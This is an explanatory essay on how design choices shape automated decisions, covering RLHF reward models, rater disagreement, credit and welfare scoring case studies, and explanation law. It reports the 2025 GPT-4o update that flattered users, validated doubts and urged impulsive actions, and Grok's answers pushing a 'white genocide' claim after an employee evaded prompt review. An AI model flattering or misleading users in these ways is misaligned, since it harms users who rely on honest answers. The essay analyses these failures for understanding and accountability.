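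If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants and their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one creditworthy applicant in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they use the same model, all five will refuse one in ten. Conventional choices push lenders towards using the same model, so Ganesh and colleagues recommend arbitrary choices over conventional ones where uniformity is the greater danger and an intentional choice is not possible. They acknowledge that the public may object, citing a 2024 study in which people strongly disliked randomness in automated decisions.

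Another reason for caution is that a random seed, unlike a fair lottery, does not give everyone the same chance. The seed makes no difference to applicants far from the cutoff, and Ganesh and colleagues report that arbitrariness tends to affect groups more when developers have little data about them.

### How raters' preferences become a reward

Developers of language models make similar choices, but at more stages. They select the text the model first learns from, and then usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. For this second stage, they choose the prompts, decide which answers raters see, recruit the raters and write their instructions.

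In a common version, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a number, r, so that the numbers predict the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters pick a flattering answer over a plain one in 70 per cent of pairs. The formula gives 0.7 when the flattering answer's reward is higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The model is then rewarded for flattery, even though nobody instructed it to flatter people.

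Further training can turn this moderate preference into near-constant flattery. A standard method maximises the reward while penalising the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the odds of a flattering answer are the earlier odds multiplied by e^(0.85/β). If the model previously flattered half the time and β is 1, it will flatter 70 per cent of the time, matching the raters' choices. If β is 0.2, it will flatter almost 99 per cent of the time, although the raters preferred the plain answer in three pairs out of ten. OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it was too flattering.

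The way developers combine ratings also affects the reward gap. Suppose three raters judge each pair independently, each prefers flattery 70 per cent of the time, and the developer keeps only the majority verdict. The majority then prefers flattery in 78.4 per cent of pairs, and the reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.29, though the raters' preferences have not changed.

Reward models may also fail to match people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges on pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as flattery, length or vagueness. The models favoured the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer one 60.1 per cent. Across all the features, their choices differed from those of the majority of human raters in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. A developer could therefore choose raters and instructions carefully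 and still reward something the raters did not want.

### Changing the raters and the treatment of disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied several of these choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see some offensive ones. The researchers used the ratings to train seven language models in different ways, then used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

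Raters disagreed about 85 per cent of the answers. Men rated them 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced somewhat less toxic text than models trained on men's. Several technical choices had larger effects:

| Choice | Options compared | Extra reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women instead of men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points instead of two | 0.044 |
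| Disagreement | All ratings instead of the majority verdict | 0.084 |
| Disagreement | All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |
| Training method | DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |

DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, while GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A difference of 0.01 in the table is about one percentage point.

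Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information that developers should preserve. Differences in the amount of data could also explain their results. Each answer had about three ratings, so keeping all of them gave the models roughly three times as many examples as keeping one verdict per answer, and keeping only unanimous ratings discarded most of the answers. But averaging the ratings also leaves one example per answer, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all (0.242) and much more than using the majority verdict (0.158). An average preserves some of the minority's judgement, so this comparison supports the researchers' interpretation. The evidence that the five-point scale is better is weaker, because the two-point version left out neutral ratings and so had less data.

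The results for emotional awareness depend on whose standard the evaluation uses. Black raters rated the same answers 44 per cent higher than white raters did, and conservatives rated them about 27 per cent higher than liberals did. Yet models trained on Black or conservative raters' ratings scored about 0.05 lower for emotional awareness than models trained on white or liberal raters' ratings. GPT-4o-mini assigned those scores and agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but Black and conservative raters might have scored the finished models differently. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but not that one group's ratings produce a model that everyone would find more emotionally aware.

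### Changing the question put to raters

The same people can also answer differently depending on the question they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a driving game. Each move loses the player 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. People compared short stretches of driving, and a program would have to infer from their choices what they valued.

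Suppose two cars start ten moves from the goal. Car A makes three moves away from it and collects two coins, for a total of −1. Car B makes three moves towards it and collects nothing, for a total of −3. A rater who compares points so far should prefer A, while one who compares the quality of the decisions should prefer B, because A can now finish with at most 36 points and B with 40. Under the preference formula, A has an 88 per cent chance of winning the comparison by the first rule and about a 2 per cent chance by the second. Both raters want the same thing from a car, but a program that interprets their choices using the wrong rule will infer their goals incorrectly.

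The researchers tried three ways to make people follow a chosen rule. Showing people the relevant totals and training them both worked well. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, significant for some rules and settings but not others. In a follow-up, people had to apply the rule they had learned to a new task. The training no longer worked for one of the rules, possibly because the training had tired them. The distinction between rules matters less for most language models, whose raters judge single answers, but it could matter more as developers train models on long sequences of actions.

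Small differences in wording may affect single answers too. In a survey reported in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. This is only weak evidence, because the survey had 15 participants and two pairs of prompts, and only one pair showed a statistically significant difference.

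### Written specifications and system prompts

Many developers also write a specification, a document that describes how a model should behave. Its principles can conflict. If the invented lender writes that its chatbot should encourage customers and be frank about their prospects, the specification doesn't make clear what the chatbot should tell someone who has almost no chance of a loan.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such conflicts by giving twelve leading models more than 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between values. Where the models disagreed most, they violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers found principles that contradicted each other, and others too vague to distinguish a good answer from a poor one. Disagreement between models can therefore show developers which passages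 need attention. Because the researchers did not rewrite a specification and train a model on it, their results do not show how much a clearer specification would change a model's behaviour.

A system prompt, the set of instructions that a developer or business places before the user's text, is easier to test because it changes a model's behaviour without further training. In the hint tests described earlier, the answer switched to the suggested one in about a third of the runs that included a sentence about a professor's opinion, so short additions to a prompt can affect a model's answers.

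Suppose the lender's system prompt tells a language model to "be cautious about unstable housing". An auditor could run 1,000 applications with and without that sentence, and run one version twice to see how many decisions change by chance. If adding the sentence lowers the approval rate for tenants from 60 to 48 per cent while the rate for owners stays at 70 per cent, she has good evidence that the instruction disadvantages tenants. She would not discover this effect by comparing applicants, because the sentence is in the prompt for all of them.

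## Deployed systems whose outcomes followed from design choices

Experiments show that a different target, cutoff or prompt changes what a model does. They are less useful for learning how people at work choose one. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) observed a company making such a choice.

### How a good lead became a credit score above 500

One of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at an American e-commerce and media company they call DataVector. A subsidiary, "CarCorp", collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these leads to dealers. A manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

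Staff at CarCorp disagreed about what made a good lead. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everyone accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, so the team decided to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The company had approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, so the team switched to predicting scores for the rest. The scores it had came in overlapping ranges that were awkward to reconcile. Business analysts then pointed out that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get financing, and the team defined a good lead as anyone above that threshold.

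Suppose one dealer regularly finances people who score around 480. CarCorp would send such a person to that dealer under the original target, but to no dealer under the later one. Passi and Barocas don't conclude the original target was fairer, because it would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past approvals. They report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of either version, and practical matters such as the cost and availability of data had much more influence.

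CarCorp never used the model. The model's accuracy near the threshold was little better than chance, and the company halted the project. If it had gone ahead, a rejected person could have learned from a faithful explanation that her income and housing costs suggested a low credit score, but not that CarCorp had wanted to predict something else and lacked the records to do so. Testing might not have exposed the substitution either, because, as Passi and Barocas point out, developers usually test a model against the same kind of label they trained it on.

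### Medical costs as a stand-in for medical need

The same weakness went unnoticed in a system that American hospitals were already using. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that selects patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile.

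The manufacturer had trained the tool to predict a patient's medical costs for the coming year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Cost was a defensible target because the programmes were partly meant to save money, insurers keep good records of spending, and sicker people generally cost more to treat.

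Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. However, the score predicted cost fairly accurately for both groups. Among the top 5 per cent, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

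Both findings can be true because the hospital's Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how ill these patients were.

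To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a selection in which they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained three new models on the same kinds of factors, again without race, and changed only the target:

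| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The proportion was still well below the simulation's 46.5 per cent, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance.

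Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

### Why the list of factors would have looked right

An explanation can describe a model accurately without revealing that the model predicts the wrong thing. In a hypothetical example, a tool predicts a patient's cost for next year as $1,000 for each chronic condition plus half of last year's spending, and the hospital selects every patient whose predicted cost is above $8,500.

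| Patient | Chronic conditions | Last year's spending | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| First | 4 | $10,000 | $9,000, selected |
| Second | 5 | $6,000 | $8,000, not selected |

The second patient is sicker but spent less because she could rarely get time off work to see a specialist. Relative to the prediction for an average patient, her conditions added $3,000 to hers and her past spending added nothing. Those attributions are exactly right. Her doctor would see a tool that gives significant weight to chronic illness, and the prediction may well be accurate, since she will probably find it just as hard to see a specialist next year.

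Unlike the pneumonia model's rule about asthma, nothing on this patient's list contradicts medical knowledge. A doctor who compared the two patients might notice that the less ill one ranked higher because of spending. She would still need data on many more patients, and a measure of health that didn't depend on spending, to discover that Black patients were more often ranked below less ill patients in this way.

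Obermeyer and colleagues could see the tool's inputs, scores and target, and could link them to laboratory results and diagnoses. They note that outsiders rarely get such access to a commercial system.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. When the paper appeared, they were working together on a better target for a future version of the product. The 84 per cent reduction comes from a test on stored records, so it is evidence that the remedy can work, but it does not measure how many more Black patients hospitals have since enrolled.

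### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud check

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which applications for benefits should be investigated. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher proportion of them justified, and no discrimination. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful after an earlier childcare benefits scandal, in which the government used an algorithm to profile families and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

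According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam followed more or less every recommendation for ethical AI. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that lets staff see how each factor contributes to a score. The 15 factors included assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. The city's data protection officer, an outside commission and the consultancy Deloitte were all consulted and approved. The Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, objected, which led the city to drop some factors, including age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

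The label used to train Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was a weak point from the start. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations which cases were "investigation worthy", and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says the city admitted this label was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried the label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

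The city also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much depended on that decision:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

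The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants if fairness means that a flag should be equally likely to be correct for every group, but it disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the other measures. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

By that standard the original model failed, so the city reweighted the training data. Suppose the records contain 100 applicants with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them so labelled. Counting each labelled non-Western case as 0.83 of a case and each unlabelled one as 1.25 brings both totals to 50, and the reverse weights do the same for Western applicants. A model trained on the adjusted records is less likely to treat signs of foreign nationality as signs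 of error. In Amsterdam, reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not examined.

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

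Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to the cutoff of 0.56, which was probably too low for a population with far fewer suspicious cases than the training data. The city could have raised it. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men, and the model wrongly flagged 100 men and 122 women, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in nine even if the model treated both groups alike. The true counts may make this clearer, but the pilot was small for measuring bias in several groups at once.

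Staff wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The process remained unfair because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

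An applicant could have received an accurate explanation of her score, perhaps that her assets and earlier benefits had raised it, without learning that the label was subjective or the cutoff too low. She also could not have seen that the model made more mistakes about women. The city found the reversal by comparing groups after people had checked the flagged cases. It also gave Lighthouse the code and documents, and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The journalists discovered the effect on parents through these tests. Lighthouse had to trust the aggregate results, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

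Published descriptions can also go out of date. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. It still lists more equal treatment and better accuracy than staff as advantages of the model, although the pilot found neither.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's GPT-4o update involved a different kind of target, the mixture of rewards that shapes a language model's answers. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the version released on 24 and 25 April 2025 gave sycophantic answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

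The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that a plain answer gets 0.5 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.2 towards flattery. The plain answer still scores 0.3 higher after any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher after all three.

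Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. It has since called this the wrong decision.

Some of the favourable evidence came from OpenAI's trial with users, which had the weakness that Passi and Barocas describe. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well whether or not its answers were good for people.

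VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints from users, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI's own monitoring had also shown a problem. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce even subtle updates.

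People could see that the answers were flattering without an explanation of individual outputs. Such an explanation might have traced the praise to the phrase in which a user described a business idea, but it would not have identified the reward that made praise likely. The only account of why praise became likely comes from OpenAI, which hedges it and did not publish results from retraining the model without each change. The thumbs-up reward plausibly contributed, but how much is unknown.

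### One instruction in Grok's prompt

Less than three weeks later, on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling X users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone had changed its behaviour without retraining it. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that this went on for several hours and that users noticed because the claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions.

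xAI said that somebody had modified the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, without authorisation. In the statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies. According to Neowin (2025), xAI said the person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, but did not say who it was. The public therefore learned which kind of choice had caused the answers and could not hold the person who made it to account.

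In this case, an explanation of a single output could have revealed the cause if it covered the model's entire input. The instruction was part of that input, so deleting it and running the question again would have shown its effect. An explanation limited to the user's own words would not have revealed a good reason for the answer. The change was also easy to detect because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, users might have taken them for the model's ordinary view of the subject.

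xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and inviting comments on every change. It also promised stricter review and a team to watch for problems around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, which adds that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for another incident in February.

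Publishing a prompt lets outsiders spot a troubling instruction before they see its effects. This works only if the published prompt matches the one in use, and an employee who evades review has no reason to publish her edit. A public prompt can also be badly written. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI reversed changes to Grok's prompt after Grok gave racist responses.

### How cases come to light

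These cases cannot show how common such failures are, because they are not a random sample. Passi and Barocas observed similar dynamics in several projects and wrote about CarCorp because the work of defining the problem was particularly visible there. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* acknowledges that earlier reporting, including its own, had concentrated on the worst deployments. OpenAI and xAI published their accounts after users had noticed something wrong.

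Suppose 2,000 systems are in use, and journalists following up complaints investigate 20 and find serious harm in 15. The true proportion of harmful systems could be anything from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent. Relying on complaints could lead to an overestimate, since people seldom complain about systems that work, or to an underestimate, since people who are harmed may not know it. For example, a patient whom the health-care tool passed over had no way to know that a healthier person had taken her place.

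It is also unclear how often similar choices did no harm. Cost was a common target in health care, and Obermeyer and colleagues cite an actuarial comparison of the ten most widely used tools, which judged them all by how well they predicted cost. The harm each tool did would depend on how much spending differed between equally ill patients and on what hospitals did with the scores. OpenAI says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful for training. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to draw systems at random, perhaps from a public register like the Dutch one, and test all of them, including those nobody has complained about, against outcomes that matter to the people affected.

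## What the law requires to be explained and what developers disclose

Some laws require organisations to explain a decision to the person it affects, which may help her discover that a system has failed her. Other laws require developers to disclose how they built a model.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, or had at least not properly explained why it couldn't. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

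The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The judges suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough.

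If the invented lender sent the refused applicant only its formula, she would not know what it had recorded about her. It would also have to tell her about the two missed payments and how much they counted. An explanation that names the wrong factors, however clear, does not describe what the company "actually applied". Tests of attribution methods give lenders good reason not to assume that their software names the right factors.

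A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to information that involves trade secrets. The customer may never see the formula, but the authority or court can compare it with the explanation the customer received. This protection depends on the customer's persistence. In a dispute over €10 a month, the Austrian customer had to win one case and then go back to court to enforce the result.

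The duty the Court describes covers the customer's data and how the company used them, but not why the company chose its factors or cutoff. Vredenburgh argues that people are owed that kind of reason.

### Twelve criteria in place of about 250

Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, holds data on about 68 million people. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, if the score largely determines whether a person gets a contract. On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA replaced a method that used about 250 data attributes with one that uses 12. The lawyer Michael Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (2026) that SCHUFA calls the change voluntary, while commentators think the Court's rulings made it practically unavoidable. The project had been running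 since 2022, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, so the rulings did not start it, but they may have made it harder to abandon.

The guide *The new SCHUFA score* by BBVA, a bank that already uses the score, lists the 12 criteria. Four measure the age of a person's oldest bank contract, oldest credit card, current address and newest revolving credit facility. Two count recent inquiries, one for current accounts and credit cards and the other from outside banking. Others concern instalment loans, mortgages and payment defaults. The list does not include income or savings, because SCHUFA does not store them.

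Each criterion earns a number of points, and SCHUFA says that people can easily add them up to get their score, which runs from 100 to 999. They can look up their own data free of charge. Because the points are public, they can also compare cases, as with these two invented people:

| Criterion | Has just opened a first account and credit card, no defaults | Settled a default a year ago, 20-year-old account, 15-year-old card |
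|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | 135 |
| Oldest credit card | 0 | 81 |
| Oldest bank contract | 0 | 69 |
| Total for these criteria | 264 | 285 |

If the two do equally well on the other nine criteria, the person who once defaulted gets the higher score. Under SCHUFA's rules, a default that someone has only just settled earns 100 points, which would give that person the lower score, and anyone with an outstanding default gets no score. The points could still be justified, since people with long credit histories may well be safer customers even after a default. But the comparison gives a journalist or a regulator something specific to ask about that nobody outside SCHUFA could have worked out from 250 unpublished attributes.

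A person who recalculates her score can discover that SCHUFA has the wrong date for her oldest account, but not whether a lender will accept her, because each lender chooses its own cutoff and may add other information. Her lender may also not use this score. About 25 per cent of the companies that bought SCHUFA's earlier industry scores had switched to the new one, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, and the rest have until the end of 2028.

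### Whether the simpler score predicts as well

SCHUFA kept logistic regression and removed many of the interactions between factors. In the old system, an application for a new credit card could affect six factors at once. Before the model was final, SCHUFA manager Andre Muhle told heise online that fresh data on people's behaviour would by itself have improved the predictions significantly. Dropping factors that were hard to explain offset this gain, so he expected the new score to predict defaults about as well as the old one.

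This account is unusually frank about the accuracy lost by choosing a simpler model. A comparison of the old and new scores would show no loss, but a more complex model trained on the same fresh data might have been more accurate than both. If Muhle was right, SCHUFA gave up some accuracy for a score that people could follow, so its choice would not have been settled by Rudin's rule that nobody should use a black box when a readable model performs equally well.

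The public evidence on accuracy comes mainly from SCHUFA. Huertas relays its statement that tests by corporate customers confirmed the score's predictive quality. Huertas also relays its figures that 83 per cent of people stayed in the same score class, 9 per cent moved up and 8 per cent moved down. These figures measure agreement with the old score, so they don't show which score better predicts who will pay. But a change of model can affect many people. If the figures hold for all 68 million people, more than 5 million dropped a class.

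A bank can test the score on its own customers, but only if SCHUFA keeps old data about them. In July 2026 the German media outlets NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA stores records of loans, insolvencies and debts for longer than its official retention periods. Manfred Puckhaber, whose firm advises banks on such tests, explains in banking.vision's *The Schufa shadow database* (2026) why banks want these records. A bank that uses the score in a rating system approved by its supervisor has to show that the new version separates good from bad payers in its own portfolio, usually over at least five years. SCHUFA therefore has to work out what score the new version would have given each customer in the past, which it could not do with anonymous records.

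Privacy law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so SCHUFA may have been required to erase the historical records that let banks check its score. Hesse's data protection commissioner had been investigating since spring 2025 and had published no findings when Puckhaber wrote. SCHUFA also leaves these records out when people request copies of their data, for reasons that even Puckhaber, who defends the tests, finds unconvincing. A consumer can check the addition herself, but she has to rely on banks to check the predictions.

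### Complaints about a score that anyone can add up

German consumer advice centres continued to receive complaints after the change. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the centres' federation, vzbv, describes cases from March to May 2026. Several people reported that their rating had fallen although their finances and payments had not changed. One person's rating had risen under the old system and dropped sharply a day later under the new one. The centres recorded these cases because they were striking, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how common such problems are.

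For someone in that position, the list of 12 criteria explains how SCHUFA calculates the new score but not why it is lower than the old one. The drop came from replacing one model with another, so explaining it would mean comparing the two calculations, and SCHUFA never published the old one in a form that people could follow.

Another man complained about his score of 695 because he had more than €300,000 available and no debts. The criteria do explain this case, since SCHUFA doesn't know about his savings. He might still object to a measure of creditworthiness that ignores savings, but that would be an objection to a design choice. The person who asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" was also objecting to a design choice. SCHUFA presumably found that people who frequently move are more likely to default, but the published points don't include that evidence.

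Knowing about a mistake is also not enough to correct it. One consumer told an advice centre that SCHUFA would change the recorded age of his address only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and that it did not tell him where the wrong date came from.

People can also use the published points to raise their scores. Some ways of doing so, such as paying bills before they turn into defaults, are what lenders want. But keeping an unused credit card for 15 years earns up to 81 points without making anyone more likely to repay a loan. SCHUFA found the link between old cards and good payment in the records of people who could not look up these points. If many people now keep cards just for the points, the link may weaken and the score will predict less well. Some consumers told the centres that they already feel forced to think about their scores before switching to a cheaper provider,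 so gaming the score can be costly for consumers as well as lenders.

Germany has since passed its own law on scoring, the new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which the Bundestag adopted on 17 April 2026. The government says in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) that the section contains detailed rules on which categories of data a score may use and what companies must tell people. vzbv expects it to apply from November 2026. Limits on permitted data go further than a duty to explain, because they restrict which factors can be used and so protect people who never ask for an explanation.

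### Decisions made with models that nobody can explain

SCHUFA decided against complex AI models because it wanted an explainable score. Other companies have chosen them, and the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on 21 April 2026 about what the GDPR requires of those companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The authority took comments until 26 May.

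PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes the 31-page draft. The authority places models on a scale from insightful to opaque. Its example of an insightful model predicts the price of a house in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. Such models are linear, each factor always pushes the result in the same direction, and few factors interact. For models in the middle of the scale, the authority discusses counterfactuals and attributions from SHAP and LIME, but it cites a study that found none of these methods complete enough to give a person control over a decision. Organisations may have to add their own information.

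The authority does not yet see any technique that sufficiently explains an automated decision made by an opaque model. An organisation must therefore work out before deployment whether it will be able to meet its duty to explain decisions. The invented lender, for example, might not be able to lawfully replace its formula with a language model that refuses applicants on its own.

The draft also rules out asking a language model to explain itself. In the authority's example, a model answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. The multiplication is a good reason to accept the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model reached it. The authority argues that a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. The hint tests don't support a claim that broad, but they do support the practical conclusion that someone contesting a single decision can't rely on the model's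 explanation of itself.

Under the draft, an organisation may shorten an explanation to protect trade secrets or prevent manipulation, but it must still give one. It has to show a concrete risk, rather than a general worry about business interests, and explain as much as it can. It also has to tell the person that it has held something back and why, and that she can complain to the authority or go to court. The invented lender might name missed payments and address as the main factors but withhold the signals it uses to detect forged payslips, because a list of those signals would help forgers more than honest applicants.

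In a Finnish case that the authority cites, a man asked why a lender had automatically refused him a loan. He learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language. This counterfactual explanation was enough to show, without a comparison of approval rates, that the decision depended on factors that should not have mattered. It would not have shown this if the lender had used a stand-in for sex or language, such as a postcode, or had chosen to report a counterfactual about his income instead.

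The authority said it would publish the guidance later in 2026, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's notice for a May workshop. Until then the text is a draft, and even once it is final, the courts decide what the GDPR means. Few people may be able to use it. In an earlier survey by the authority, nearly two in five of 1,480 Dutch residents did not know they could ask for a person to review an automated decision.

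### Reasons when a person makes the final decision

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved. A lender could try to avoid them by having a loan officer approve every refusal, although the SCHUFA ruling makes this harder when the officer mostly follows the score.

The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. It entitles people to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system's output for a decision that seriously affects them, even if an employee makes that decision. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on welfare benefits. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed the Act's high-risk duties for these uses to 2 December 2027.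 Since the right exists only for high-risk systems, people probably cannot rely on it before then.

In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a model made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it require specific reasons, and telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that the complexity of an algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The agency can withdraw that guidance, but the duty would remain because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

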